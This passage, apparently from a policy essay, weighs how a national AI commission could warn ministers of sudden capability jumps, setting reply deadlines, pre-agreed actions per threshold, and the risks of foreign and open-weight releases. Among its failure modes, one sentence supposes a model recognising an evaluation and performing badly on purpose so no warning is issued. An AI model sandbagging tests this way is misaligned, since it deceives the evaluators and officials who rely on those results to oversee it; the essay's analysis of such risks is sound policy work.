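The two-week gap between the test result and the release is realistic. In summer 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the American government's request so that officials could assess it, then released it to everyone about two weeks later (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*).

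The commission does some good here because ministers hear about the jump 11 days before the release, whereas an annual report might have told them months afterwards. They can use the time to warn power companies and hospitals to fix known weaknesses, and to ask the developer for a delay. The commission would have to keep the technical details private for a while, but it could announce that it had issued urgent advice so that ministers couldn't deny receiving it.

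Thirty days is too long to wait for ministers' reply when a single new model brings a sudden jump in capability. In this example, the reply is due 19 days after the model becomes publicly available. The deadline would be fine if AI improved smoothly, because even at a doubling every four months, the length of tasks it can complete grows by only about a fifth in 30 days. Cutting the deadline to 72 hours would mostly produce replies promising to look into the matter, so parliament would do better to decide in advance what action follows from each threshold. For instance, it could require the national cybersecurity agency to warn essential services within a day, and bar public bodies from buying the model until someone has checked it. The commission's finding would then trigger the action, and ministers would have 30 days to explain whether to continue it. This gives the commission's nine unelected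 members more power than advisers normally have, which is a good reason for parliament to vote on the thresholds and the actions together.

Even that version fails in several ways. For the first 28 days the commission doesn't know about the model, although it is already working inside the company, as the agent in the Medicare portal was. The country can't order a foreign developer to report it sooner, and the testing institute has access only because the developer agreed to it. The model might also recognise the test and do badly on purpose, in which case the commission never issues its advice. Another possibility is that the jump comes in an ability that isn't on the list. The commission could still write to ministers about it, but they would have no duty to reply and no action ready.

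An open-weight release is the worst case for the commission. If the developer in the example publishes its model's weights on day 42, thousands of people could have copied them before ministers reply on day 61, let alone before a new law takes effect around day 300.
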